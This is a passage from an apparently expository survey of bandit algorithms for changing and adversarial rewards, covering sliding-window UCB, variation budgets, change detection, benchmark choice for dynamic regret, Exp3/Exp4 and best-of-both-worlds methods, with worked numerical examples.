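They also prove that periodic restarts leave the worst-case regret of these methods linear in T. The regret is linear only if the number of restarts is fixed or the number of changes grows with it. If there is only one change, it can harm the learner only until the next restart, so a UCB learner whose number of restarts grows with T, for example as T^(1/3), still has sublinear regret.

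### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Garivier and Moulines's sliding-window UCB bases each index on the last τ rounds only. For rewards between 0 and 1, the index is

average reward from the arm in the window + √(ξ ln min(t, τ) / n),

where n is the number of times the learner played the arm within the window and ξ is a constant above 1/2. The window counts rounds of the game, so an arm's record empties while the learner plays other arms. Once τ rounds have passed without a play, the arm has no record left and the learner must try it again. This deals with both weaknesses, because no arm goes unobserved for longer than τ rounds and no reward counts for longer than that either.

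Discounted UCB, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed in 2006, gives rewards less weight as they age. A reward that is s rounds old gets weight γˢ, for some γ slightly below 1, in both the average and the count of plays. The algorithm's effective memory is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and with γ = 1 it is the same as UCB1.

The analysis of the sliding window has two main terms. Let Υ be the number of changes and Δ the smallest gap that a given arm has in any round when it isn't the best. The learner plays that arm wrongly at most about

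(4ξ ln τ / Δ²) · (T/τ) + τΥ

times, leaving out smaller terms. The first term is the cost of relearning in each of T/τ windows that the arm is worse. The second allows τ bad rounds after every change, until the outdated rewards have left the window. A long window reduces the first term and increases the second. Garivier and Moulines set τ = 2√(T ln T / Υ), which gives a regret of order √(ΥT ln T). For discounted UCB they set γ = 1 − √(Υ/T)/4 and obtain order √(ΥT) · ln T. Apart from the logarithms, both match the √T limit.

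With T = 10,000 and two changes, the window is 429 rounds long. According to the first term, dismissing an arm with a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,200 plays, more than the window holds, so the bound is useless in this example. The algorithm does better than its bound. If we ignore noise and find the split at which the two indices are equal, the worse arm gets about 19% of the plays. If nothing ever changes, the regret is roughly 190, compared with about 30 for a well-tuned UCB by the same calculation. The learner incurs this extra regret by guarding against changes, whether or not any occur.

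Both settings require knowing the number of changes and the horizon T in advance. If changes occur at a constant rate, the window can't grow with T, and the regret bound becomes proportional to T.

The simulations show how forgetting old rewards helps when averages change. In the first, three arms gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 over 10,000 rounds, except that the third arm's probability was 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB1 found the improved third arm quickly, because it had rarely played that arm and its bonus was still large. After round 5,000 it took a very long time to go back to the first arm, because after 2,000 plays averaging 0.9, the third arm needed about 8,000 more averaging 0.4 before its overall average fell to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained. The two forgetting methods adapted much faster, and discounting did almost as well as the window.

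In the second simulation, one arm's reward probability stayed at 0.5 while the other's rose and fell smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9. Unlike UCB1, the forgetting methods followed the cycles. However, Garivier and Moulines had tuned the parameters for the horizon and the number of changes, so the comparison favors methods that depend on such knowledge.

### A budget for gradual change

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits how much the averages move in total, rather than how many times they change. Counting changes makes little sense when averages drift a little in every round. The largest change in any arm's average in each round, summed over the horizon, must be at most V, the variation budget. One jump from 0 to 1 uses up a budget of 1, and so do a hundred steps of 0.01.

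They proved that the lowest possible worst-case dynamic regret is of order

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms K. For a fixed budget this is larger than √T, because the budget allows many small changes.

The lower bound for two arms comes from dividing the horizon into batches of length D and tossing a coin at the start of each batch to decide which arm is better. The better arm's average is higher by about 1/√D, which is too little for the learner to identify that arm reliably within D rounds. The learner therefore loses on the order of √D per batch, or T/√D over the whole horizon. The averages move by at most 1/√D per batch, or T/D^(3/2) overall, and this total cannot exceed the budget V. The shortest batch allowed is therefore (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With T = 10,000 and V = 1, there are about 22 batches of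 464 rounds, and the better arm's average is higher by just under 0.05.

Besbes and colleagues' algorithm also works in batches. At the start of each, it restarts Exp3, a randomised method whose guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards. Over a batch of D rounds, Exp3 loses on the order of √D compared with the best fixed arm. If the averages move by v in total during the batch, the best arm's average in any round exceeds that fixed arm's by at most 2v, which adds at most 2vD to the loss. Summed over all batches, the losses are of order T/√D + VD, and setting D to about (T/V)^(2/3) balances the two terms.

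The experiments testing this rate used two arms whose averages followed sine waves, with horizons T between 3,000 and 40,000 rounds and 20,000 repetitions of each. With the budget V fixed at 3, regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. When V grew like √T, the measured exponent was 0.92 and the predicted one 0.83. The measured exponents were above the predicted ones at every growth rate tested, so the experiments confirm the trend better than the exact rate. If V grows in proportion to T, no method can have sublinear regret.

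### Not knowing how often rewards change

The sliding window needs Υ and the batches need V, but a learner seldom knows either. One response is to discard old data only when there is evidence of a change, rather than on a schedule. The learner runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, tests each arm's rewards for a shift, and restarts the algorithm when the test indicates one. It must also play every arm now and then, even those that look bad, so that the test has data on them.

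*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) and *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) analyse such combinations by adding the losses from forced plays, from the delay between a change and the alarm, and from the bandit algorithm's regret between restarts. False and late alarms could add regret as large as the whole horizon, so the proofs ensure that they are very unlikely. The procedure in the 2025 paper withholds the rewards of forced plays from the bandit algorithm. This wastes data, but the algorithm's guarantee for constant averages then applies unchanged, and one can substitute a different algorithm without redoing the proof.

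How many forced plays are enough? Jones and colleagues give a rough calculation, here adapted to two arms. If the learner plays the apparently worse arm with probability p in each round, this costs pΔT as long as nothing changes. To detect a change of size Δ takes about 1/Δ² plays, which take 1/(pΔ²) rounds to collect, and each of those rounds costs about Δ. With L changes the delays cost L/(pΔ). The two costs are equal when

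p = √(L/T) / Δ.

For two changes, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, p is about 14% and each cost is 141. But the formula contains L.

AdSwitch, published by Peter Auer, Pratik Gajane and Ronald Ortner in 2019, was one of the first two methods to reach the optimal rate without knowing the number of changes in advance. It eliminates arms that appear worse and occasionally checks whether they have improved. Each check tests for an improvement of a particular size ε and takes about 1/ε² plays, made nearly in succession so that the arm is unlikely to change partway through. In each round, AdSwitch starts a check of size ε with probability ε√(ℓ/(KT)), where ℓ starts at one and increases by one with each detected change. Checks for large improvements are therefore more frequent and much shorter.

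With these probabilities, the learner loses about the same amount before a suitable check, however large the improvement it has missed. Suppose an eliminated arm becomes better than the rest by ε. The learner loses ε per round until the next suitable check, which takes about √(KT/ℓ)/ε rounds, so it loses about √(KT/ℓ) in total. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and ℓ = 1, an improvement of 0.1 goes unchecked for about 1,400 rounds and one of 0.4 for about 350, and the learner loses about 141 in either case.

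The checks themselves also add little regret. An arm with gap Δ has to improve by more than Δ to matter, so the learner checks for improvements of size Δ, 2Δ, 4Δ and so on. Each doubling halves the expected regret from checking, and the sum stays below 2√(ℓT/K) for each arm. The total regret is of order √(KLT), up to logarithms, which matches the best possible rate. The method can require a lot of computation, though. Jones and colleagues note that a naive implementation needs on the order of Kt³ operations to test for changes.

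L still includes changes that require no relearning. If the second arm's average falls from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, the first arm remains the best choice. Joe Suk and Samory Kpotufe proposed in 2022 to count only significant changes. An arm has become unsafe if, over some stretch of n rounds, its total shortfall from the best arm of each round is at least √(Kn), which is about the loss that learning causes anyway. A significant change occurs once every arm has become unsafe since the last significant change. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the gap has to last 200 rounds to make an arm unsafe. Their method achieves a regret of order √(KST), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of significant changes plus one, and it doesn't need to be given S or L.

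### A target that is good enough

All these methods keep checking inferior arms because one of them might have become the best. A learner that only needs a good enough arm may be able to stop checking. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) measures the loss against a fixed target s. The loss in a round is s − μ if the chosen arm's average μ is below s, and zero otherwise. With a target of 0.55 in the example, the loss is 0.05 for playing the second arm and zero for playing the first.

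If the averages never change and at least one arm is above the target, the total loss can stay below a constant however long the game lasts. The same is true for a learner that knows a threshold between the two averages, as an earlier section showed. If the averages change but stay constant within each of L stretches, the bound is L times as large, provided the learner knows when each stretch begins. Zhang and colleagues proved that without this knowledge, the worst-case loss is of order L ln T whenever L is at least 2, so even a single change makes it grow with the horizon T.

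The hard case has two arms with normal noise of variance 1 and averages s + Δ and s − Δ, which swap at every change. When there is only one change, it shifts both arms' averages, so a complete record of the game shows roughly when it happened, whichever arms the learner played. The number of possible times grows with T, so the record must contain information of order ln T.

A reward carries little information when the learner's current arm is almost certainly above the target, because the reward then almost certainly comes from the better distribution. Zhang and colleagues show that the information gained in a round is at most 4Δ² times the probability that the learner is playing the wrong arm. The expected number of wrong plays is therefore at least of order ln T / Δ², and each adds Δ to the regret.

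Their algorithm attains the same order. It stays with one arm until the average of its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rewards is clearly below the target, and then searches for another. The test is strict because a lax one would raise false alarms over T rounds. In the example with a target of 0.55, the algorithm would need about 30,000 rewards to abandon an arm that averages 0.5.

Despite the peril suggested by the title, a logarithm is small compared with the √T dynamic regret that a change can cause. The argument for √T relied on another arm improving unnoticed while the learner's arm stayed as good as before. Such a change adds no regret here. A harmful change has to affect the arm that the learner is already playing, so the learner gets evidence of it without extra exploration.

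Zhang and colleagues also found that the loss stays constant despite changes in the averages if one arm is always above the target and no arm ever drops from above it to below. It is then enough to play the arm with the highest average if that average reaches the target, and to pick an arm at random otherwise.

### Comparing averages from different days

Changing averages can mislead a learner even when the best arm stays the same. Fiez, Gamez and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference*, describe how this can happen in the kind of experiment that their employer, Amazon, runs. They call it a case study, but it opens with "Imagine a setting", so it may not describe one particular test.

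A retailer's web page has shown message A for a year, and a marketer wants to know whether message B is better. Thompson sampling divides visitors between the two messages and, after day 8, sends most of them to A. On day 14 the marketer tests for a significant difference and finds none, partly because B has had so few visitors. A few days later the marketer sees from the daily figures that B did better than A on most days.

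This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which comparing totals gives the opposite result from comparing within each group. The invented numbers below show how it can arise.

| | Visitors shown A | A's success rate | Visitors shown B | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 5.5% | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| Day 2 | 9,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 11% |
| Both days | 10,000 | 9.55% | 2,000 | 7.65% |

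Day 1 is a poor day for both messages, and A happens to come out slightly ahead. Thompson sampling then gives B about an 11% chance of being the better message, so on day 2 it sends B about a tenth of the visitors. Day 2 is a good day for both, and B does better. But A's lead in the totals grows, because nine tenths of A's visitors came on the good day, compared with only half of B's. Based on these totals, Thompson sampling lowers B's chance of being better to about 1 in 500, and B gets about 20 of the 10,000 visitors on day 3.

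Suppose A's rate stays at 10% and B's at 11% until day 14. B is ahead on thirteen of the fourteen days, but even if B kept getting 20 visitors a day, A would still lead in the totals by 10.0% to 8.0%. More data from A only strengthens the algorithm's mistaken conclusion that A is better.

Fiez and colleagues recommend estimating each message's cumulative gain, the number of successes it would have had if every visitor had seen it. The estimate divides each success by the algorithm's probability of showing that message that day. In the invented example, A's estimate after two days is 55/0.5 + 900/0.9 = 1,110 and B's is 43/0.5 + 110/0.1 = 1,186. But each of B's successes on day 2 counts as ten, so B's estimate has a standard error of about 100, and its lead could easily be luck.

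Their procedure avoids such small probabilities by showing all remaining messages equally often. It drops a message only when another's cumulative gain is higher by more than a confidence bound that stays valid however often the data are checked. Bad messages get more visitors than under Thompson sampling, and a dropped message may later become the best. Fiez and colleagues accept both drawbacks because marketers want to settle on a winner, and offer no strong guarantee for averages that change arbitrarily.

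## Which informed agent to compare with when rewards keep changing

A marketer who wants to settle on one message would compare a learner with the best single message. Dynamic regret instead compares it with the best message in each round, so the same learner can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

Suppose the arms with averages 0.6 and 0.5 swap places every 1,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that must keep to one arm earns 5,500 on average, whichever arm it plays. A learner that picks arms at random also earns 5,500, so it has no regret against that agent, like the random guesser in Recht's colour game. A learner that plays the worse arm for the first 300 rounds of each 1,000 and the better arm for the rest earns 5,700. Its regret is −200 against the fixed arm but 300 against an agent that switches to the better arm at every swap. As Besbes and colleagues point out,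 low regret against the best fixed arm does not guarantee low regret against the agent that switches, and the gap between the two agents' earnings can grow in proportion to T.

The agent that switches can be just as poor a standard. Suppose there are two arms, and before every round each arm's average reward is independently reset to 0 or 1 with equal chance. An agent that knows the current averages can find an arm with an average of 1 in three rounds out of four, so it earns 0.75 per round on average. A learner sees only past rewards, which carry no information about the next reset, so it earns 0.5 per round on average whatever it does. Over 10,000 rounds, every learner therefore has an expected dynamic regret of 2,500.

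The same rewards can also be described as independent fair coin flips, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 in every round. Both averages are then always 0.5, so every learner has zero regret. No record of play could be evidence for one description over the other, because any given sequence of rewards has the same probability under both.

### What counts as a change

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, trace the trouble to the usual definition, which calls a bandit problem non-stationary if its reward distributions change over time. A reward distribution is part of a model of how rewards arise, and several models may fit the same rewards. One model that always fits gives each round a distribution that puts all its weight on the reward that actually occurs. Under this model, the distributions change constantly even in the ordinary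 example with averages of 0.6 and 0.5. An agent that knows each round's distribution can then predict every reward exactly, which no learner can do.

Liu and colleagues' own definition refers only to rewards. A problem is stationary if, for any list of arms played in order at any distinct times, the probabilities of the resulting rewards depend on the list but not on the times. They prove that this definition classifies two problems alike whenever every policy would have the same experience in both. For example, suppose two fair coins land independently in odd rounds but always match in even rounds. Their joint distribution changes, but a learner that sees only one coin per round cannot detect the change, so the definition counts the problem as stationary.

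They also require a benchmark to agree with the ordinary informed agent in stationary problems and to come close to it in nearly stationary ones. In their test case, the first arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 in every round. The second arm's average is 0 or 1 and is redrawn with probability q before each round. The problem is stationary if q = 0, because the average never changes, and also if q = 1, because the second arm is then a fair coin.

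The proposed benchmark is an agent that knows all past rewards of every arm, going back indefinitely before the game. In each round, it plays the arm with the highest expected reward given that record. If the arms' average rewards never change, the agent can learn them from this record. The table gives the long-run reward per round for this agent, two common benchmarks and the best possible learner.

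| Chance of a redraw, q | Agent that knows the current averages | Informed agent that keeps to one arm | Agent that knows all past rewards | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.898 | 0.880 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.808 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

An agent that knows the current averages gets 0.90 however quickly they change, which is too high a standard when q is near 1. The reward of an agent that keeps to one arm drops to 0.80 as soon as q is above zero, so a good learner can have large negative regret against it when changes are rare. Only the proposed benchmark changes smoothly between the two stationary cases.

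At intermediate values of q, a learner still can't match the benchmark. At q = 0.2, the best learner stays with the second arm while it keeps giving rewards, and after a 0 it plays the first arm for 14 rounds before trying again. Because the benchmark agent sees the second arm's rewards without having to play it, the best learner collects about 0.042 less reward per round, or more than 400 less over 10,000 rounds. A learner could by definition match a Bayes-optimal agent, but Liu and colleagues avoid using one as a benchmark because it can complicate the analysis.

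### When the benchmark changes the ranking

The choice of benchmark can change which learner looks best across environments, but not within a single environment, where every learner's reward is subtracted from the same number. In the same test case, one learner might always play the first arm, while another first plays the second arm ten times, then stays with it if every play yields a reward and otherwise switches to the first arm for good.

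If q = 0, over 10,000 rounds the learner that never experiments collects on average 1,000 less reward than the informed agent, and the one that experiments collects 4 less. If q = 1, always playing the first arm is optimal, so experimenting reduces the learner's reward by about 6. Half of that loss comes from the small chance that a fair coin gives a reward ten times in a row.

Dynamic regret adds 1,000 to each learner's loss when q = 1, because the agent that knows the current averages earns 0.9 per round. The worst-case dynamic regret is then 1,000 without the experiment and 1,006 with it, so the learner that never experiments ranks higher by this criterion. Against the agent that knows all past rewards, the worst-case regret is 1,000 without the experiment and 6 with it.

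### Information that soon loses its value

Thompson sampling can behave differently under two descriptions of the same rewards. Suppose q = 1. If it models the second arm as a fair coin, it never plays that arm, because the arm's average reward of 0.5 is less than the first arm's 0.8. If it models the arm as having an average that is redrawn as 0 or 1 each round, it samples a 1 in half of all rounds and plays the second arm in those rounds. It then earns an average of 0.65 per round instead of 0.8.

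*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example in which Thompson sampling does very badly when rewards keep changing. One coin is known to pay a dollar with probability 0.99. Each of the others comes from a bag in which 1% of coins always pay a dollar and the rest never pay, and before every toss each is replaced, with probability 0.99, by a new draw from the bag. With enough coins, Thompson sampling almost always samples a payoff probability of 1 for at least one of these others, so it tosses such a coin. It then earns at most 2 cents per toss on average, while the known coin would earn 99. Thompson sampling does not account for what the paper calls information durability, which is how long an observation stays useful for predicting rewards.

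Their fix, predictive sampling, draws a whole sequence of future rewards from the posterior, computes each arm's current expected reward given that sequence, and plays the arm with the highest value. When a coin is replaced almost every round, its future rewards provide little information about its present state. The estimate for each unknown coin therefore stays below 0.04, and the algorithm always tosses the known one. In the usual stationary problems, predictive sampling is equivalent to Thompson sampling.

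Predictive sampling reduces the excess exploration but doesn't always remove it. In the test case with a first arm at 0.8, it may try the second arm whenever q is below 0.4. The best learner never does so once q exceeds 0.25, because a success then lasts too briefly to make up for the failed attempts. The method also needs a model of how rewards change.

Zhang and colleagues cite this work for the view that dynamic regret can push designers towards overly aggressive exploration, which seems only half right. If the process by which rewards change is known, minimising expected dynamic regret is the same as maximising expected reward, so an algorithm that minimised it exactly would explore the right amount. Thompson sampling explores too much because it tries to identify the best arm in the current round, even when that information will be useless in the next.

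### When the best arm seldom changes

The case for dynamic regret is that in many problems a learner can keep up with the best arm, and then the standard asks for something worth having. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, give an algorithm whose dynamic regret is of order

√(KT(S + 1)),

up to logarithms, where S is the number of times the identity of the best arm changes. The algorithm doesn't need to know S. If two arms' averages rise and fall together in every round but the first stays 0.1 ahead, S is zero and the expression is 141 for 10,000 rounds. In the example where nature redraws both averages every round, S is about 2,500 even if ties never count as changes. The expression is then about 7,000, which is no use when every learner loses 2,500.

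The algorithm, ArmSwitch, can't rely on ordinary averages, because rewards may drift freely while the best arm stays the same. It chooses arms at random and compares their total rewards over the same stretch of rounds, counting plays so that both arms have an equal chance of contributing. If one arm clearly beats another over some stretch, the loser was not the best arm throughout that stretch, so ArmSwitch drops it. Once it has dropped every arm, the best arm must have changed, so the algorithm starts again. Before restarting, it retests dropped arms at random, as AdSwitch does.

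Counting changes of the best arm still exaggerates the difficulty if they are predictable. If one arm is best by day and the other by night, S keeps growing, but a learner that knows the schedule has almost nothing to learn. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, therefore measure change by the entropy rate H of the sequence of best arms. This is the average uncertainty about the next best arm that remains when all the previous ones are known. They prove that Thompson sampling's dynamic regret per round is at most

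σ√(2KH),

where σ² measures the noise and is 1/4 for rewards between 0 and 1.

The proof uses information gain to bound regret. In each round, the square of Thompson sampling's expected regret is at most 2σ²K times the information it gains about the best arm. The total information gained is at most HT, the uncertainty in the whole sequence of best arms. Together, these limits bound the sum of the squared regrets. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the sum of the regrets, and dividing by T gives the result.

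With two arms and a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the best arm changes in any round, H is about 0.001 and the bound is 0.032 per round. When the gap between the arms is 0.1, random choice loses 0.05 per round, so the bound guarantees an improvement. If the best arm changes ten times as often, the bound rises to 0.089, which is more than random choice loses. Min and Russo also prove that no algorithm can improve much on the rate. For any average time τ between changes of the best arm (with τ at least K), there is a problem in which every learner loses at least on the order of σ√(K/τ) per round.

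In their simulations of two arms, a common fluctuation moved both arms' average rewards up and down together, while slower fluctuations moved each one separately. In one run the best arm changed only five times in 1,000 rounds, although the averages were extremely volatile. The regret of Thompson sampling depended on the speed of the separate fluctuations and hardly at all on the common one. However, the version with exact posteriors was given the process that generated the changes, and the theorem also assumes that this process is known, while ArmSwitch's guarantee holds without that knowledge.

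Min and Russo accept that when the environment changes too fast to learn, the best arm of each round is "not a reasonable benchmark or learning target". They let the designer choose an easier sequence of arms as the benchmark, such as the best sequence that switches at most m times, or one that switches only when its current arm falls more than D behind the best. Thompson sampling can aim at that sequence, and its regret against it depends on how much information is needed to follow it. For instance, if each arm's average reward is a fixed part plus a rapid fluctuation, the learner can aim at the arm with the highest fixed part and treat the fluctuation as noise.

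The sequence that tolerates a shortfall of D also connects this approach to the variation budget. A larger D means less reward per round but fewer switches. Balancing the two gives the usual T^(2/3) rate for a fixed budget, except that only changes in the gaps between arms count toward the budget, and shifts shared by all arms do not.

### Low regret against both agents

A learner may not know which standard suits its environment. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, note that a constant environment with a few temporary disturbances can look exactly like a changing one. They ask whether one algorithm can have regret of order √(KT) against the best fixed arm and also of order √(SKT) against the best arm of every round when the rewards change S − 1 times. This is difficult because the second bound seems to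 require more exploration than the first allows.

Their simplest example, restated in terms of rewards, divides 10,000 rounds into 100 stretches of 100. The first arm always pays 0.5. The second pays 0, except that in each stretch it may pay 1 for a single run of up to 50 rounds. The first arm is therefore the best fixed arm, and a learner that always plays it has no regret relative to a fixed arm. But its dynamic regret can reach 25 per stretch, or 2,500 in total.

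Another learner tries the second arm in a tenth of rounds and, when that arm gives a reward, stays with it until the rewards stop. It needs about ten rounds to find a run. If every run lasts 50 rounds, its dynamic regret is at most 10 per stretch, and it collects at least 15 more per stretch than the fixed arm. If there are no runs, it collects 5 less per stretch than the fixed arm, or 500 less in total, which is well above √T = 100.

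The learner can't tell in advance which case it faces, so Qian and Wei's algorithm adjusts how often it explores by tracking both kinds of regret. They prove that it achieves both rates, up to logarithms, if the rewards have no noise, the learner knows S, and the rewards are all fixed before the game. The last condition is essential because no algorithm achieves both rates against an opponent that reacts to the learner. Such an opponent can end a good run as soon as the learner finds it, so the learner loses reward by exploring and gains nothing from what it finds.

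## Guarantees that assume nothing about how rewards are generated

Rewards in Qian and Wei's setting need not follow any probability distribution. An opponent fills in a table before the game, with one reward for each arm in each round, and the learner sees only the reward for the arm it plays. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues developed the theory of this adversarial bandit problem in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002). Their motivating example is a sender that repeatedly chooses a route for data packets through a network, where the statistical law governing the delays may be unknown. Auer and colleagues assume only that each reward lies between 0 and 1.

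The learner competes with the best fixed arm in hindsight. If xₐ(t) is arm a's reward in round t, that arm's total is

G = maxₐ [xₐ(1) + … + xₐ(T)],

and regret is G minus the learner's expected total. The expectation covers only the learner's own random choices, because the table itself is not random.

### Foresight in exchange for freedom

The benchmark agent knows the whole table in advance, but it must play one arm throughout. This restriction is why a random guesser had no regret in Recht's guessing game from *Should Have Known Better*. If the colours alternate between red and blue for 10,000 rounds, anyone who noticed the pattern would soon guess right every time, but the benchmark agent would be right in only 5,000 rounds.

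If 9,000 of the 10,000 colours are red, the restricted agent scores 9,000, and a learner with a regret of 310 scores 8,690. On the alternating sequence, a learner with the same regret scores only 4,690. A regret bound therefore guarantees a high score only if the best single arm scores highly. Recht suspects a similar sleight of hand in claims that a forecaster's predictions are calibrated, which involve a comparison with "something that you probably don't actually care about".

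### Why the learner has to randomise

For any deterministic rule that chooses between two arms, an opponent can write a reward table that gives the learner 0 in every round. The opponent goes through the rounds in order, works out which arm the rule will play next, and writes 0 for that arm and 1 for the other. Over 10,000 rounds, the two arms' totals add up to 10,000, so one of them is at least 5,000, and the learner's regret is therefore at least 5,000.

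UCB1 is such a rule once we specify how it breaks ties, and it can lose about 6,000 even on the much simpler table adapted from Mendelson and Tadmor.

A learner that picks an arm by coin toss in every round is safe from the first kind of table, because the opponent knows the probabilities but not the outcomes. But on average it collects only half of the two arms' combined total, which is 5,000 when 9,000 of the colours are red. A learner therefore has to favour the arm that has done better while remaining hard to predict.

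### How Exp3 works

Exp3 stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It gives each of the K arms a weight wₐ, starting at 1, and uses a small constant γ. In each round it does the following:

1. It plays arm a with probability pₐ = (1 − γ)wₐ/W + γ/K, where W is the sum of the weights.
2. It estimates the played arm's reward as x̂ₐ = xₐ/pₐ and every other arm's reward as 0.
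3. It multiplies each arm's weight by exp(γx̂ₐ/K).

Dividing by pₐ makes up for the rounds in which the learner doesn't see the arm's reward. If it plays an arm with probability 0.1 and the reward is 1, the estimate is 10 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, which averages to 1. The estimate is correct on average whatever the table contains. Fiez and colleagues' estimate of cumulative gain works the same way.

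With two arms, the ratio of the weights is exp(γD/2), where D is the difference between the arms' estimated total rewards. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the recommended γ is about 0.009, so a lead of 500 makes the leading arm's weight about nine times the other's. The term γ/K gives every arm at least that probability of being chosen in each round. Without it, Exp3 could almost stop choosing an arm whose early rewards were low and miss a later improvement.

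### The proof of the √(TK ln K) bound

The proof bounds the growth of ln W over the whole game from below and from above. W starts at K, and at the end it is at least the weight of the best fixed arm. If Ĝ is that arm's estimated total, ln W therefore grows by at least

(γ/K)Ĝ − ln K.

For the upper limit, take a single round, in which W grows by the weighted average of exp(γx̂ₐ/K). No exponent exceeds 1, because pₐ is at least γ/K. The inequality e^z ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z² therefore applies, and it leaves two sums to control:

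- Σ pₐx̂ₐ is exactly the reward that the learner receives, because the probability cancels.
- Σ pₐx̂ₐ² is at most Σ x̂ₐ, whose expected value is the sum of all the arms' rewards in that round.

The first sum connects the weights to the learner's total reward. The second measures the noise in the estimates. Over the whole game, the arms' rewards add up to at most KG, since no arm's total exceeds G. Combining the two limits, taking expectations and rearranging gives

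regret ≤ (e − 1)γG + K ln K / γ.

The first term is the cost of random plays and noisy estimates, which rises with γ. The second is the cost of learning slowly from equal weights, which falls with γ. G is at most T, so setting γ = √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)) gives a regret of at most

2.63 √(TK ln K).

The proof doesn't use independence, constant averages or any other property of the rewards beyond their range. It requires the expected value of x̂ₐ to equal xₐ, which holds as long as a round's rewards don't depend on the arm the learner draws in that round. All the randomness comes from the learner, so its designer knows the distribution exactly.

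### Comparing Exp3 with UCB1

If the rewards are independent draws, the guarantees of both algorithms hold. The table gives the bounds for two arms with a gap of 0.1.

| Horizon T | Exp3 | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 310 | 737 |
| 1 million | 3,097 | 1,106 |
| 100 million | 31,000 | 1,474 |

At 10,000 rounds, Exp3 has the better bound even though it assumes much less, mainly because UCB1's bound is so loose. The bounds cross at about 86,000 rounds. Beyond that, UCB1's bound is better by a growing margin because it assumes independent draws.

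In a rough calculation that ignores noise, Exp3 has a regret of about 155 over 10,000 rounds and 16,000 over 100 million, compared with about 46 and 92 for a well-tuned UCB. Exp3's regret is higher because its small γ, which protects it against the worst reward table, also makes it slow to respond to a constant gap between arms.

Auer and colleagues attribute the difference between √T and ln T to worst-case bounds letting the rewards depend on T. This explains the worst case, but not why Exp3's regret grows like √T even when the gap is fixed.

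Exp3's guarantee also covers only its average regret over its own random choices. The reward estimate for an arm played with probability p has a variance of up to about 1/p, and in a single run the errors can add up to a regret of order T^(3/4), or about 1,000 at T = 10,000. The variant Exp3.P adds a confidence bonus to the estimates. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most about 2,900 with probability 99%. This bound is weak in absolute terms, but it grows only like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

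### Competing with a set of strategies

The single-arm benchmark was too weak in the alternating-colours example because no single colour does well. Auer and colleagues' Exp4 uses a stronger benchmark, the best of N strategies, called experts, that the designer chooses in advance. In each round, every expert assigns a probability to each arm, and the learner combines these probabilities using a weight for each expert. After the reward arrives, Exp4 estimates each arm's reward as Exp3 does, credits each expert with the estimated reward of its recommendation, and updates the weights exponentially.

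The regret against the best expert is at most 2.63√(TK ln N), if one of the experts recommends all arms equally. Suppose the experts in the guessing game are "always red", "always blue", the two alternating sequences and the uniform expert. On the alternating sequence the best expert scores 10,000 and the regret bound is 472, so the learner is guaranteed at least 9,528 on average. That is about twice the 4,690 that Exp3 guarantees, although Exp3's regret bound is slightly stronger.

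One could instead run Exp3 with each expert as an arm. With 1,000 experts, the bound over 10,000 rounds would be about 21,900, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000. Exp4's bound is 978, because playing an arm provides evidence about every expert that recommended it. But Exp4's bound still grows with the number of experts, N. If the set contains every possible sequence of colours, the best expert is the agent that knows all the rewards in advance and can choose any colour in each round. N is then 2^10,000 and the bound is about 31,000, which is again above the maximum possible regret.

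Auer and colleagues also compare the learner with agents that may switch arms. If the designer sets a limit of S − 1 switches in advance, regret is of order √(SKT ln(KT)). This extends the guarantees for rewards with changing averages to arbitrary rewards, but again only against agents that switch rarely.

### One algorithm for both kinds of rewards

A learner seldom knows whether its rewards are independent draws. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, gave the first algorithm with nearly the best regret rate in either case. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithms, on any table of rewards, and a power of ln T when the rewards are independent draws. As *Unifying the stochastic and the adversarial Bandits with Knapsack* (2018) explains, the algorithm starts by assuming independent draws and switches permanently to Exp3.P if the rewards appear inconsistent with that assumption.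 It must know the horizon T in advance.

In *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), Auer and Chiang refined the tests and obtained the right dependence on the gaps. They observed that one could also start from an adversarial algorithm and add exploration, as Yevgeny Seldin and Aleksandrs Slivkins did in 2014. That approach was more flexible, but its bound for independent draws was still of order ln³T.

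Two years later, Zimmert and Seldin's *Tsallis-INF* (2018) removed the extra logarithms with an algorithm that contains no tests. Under this algorithm, an arm's probability falls only with the square of its estimated shortfall from the leader, whereas under Exp3 it falls exponentially, apart from the γ/K term.

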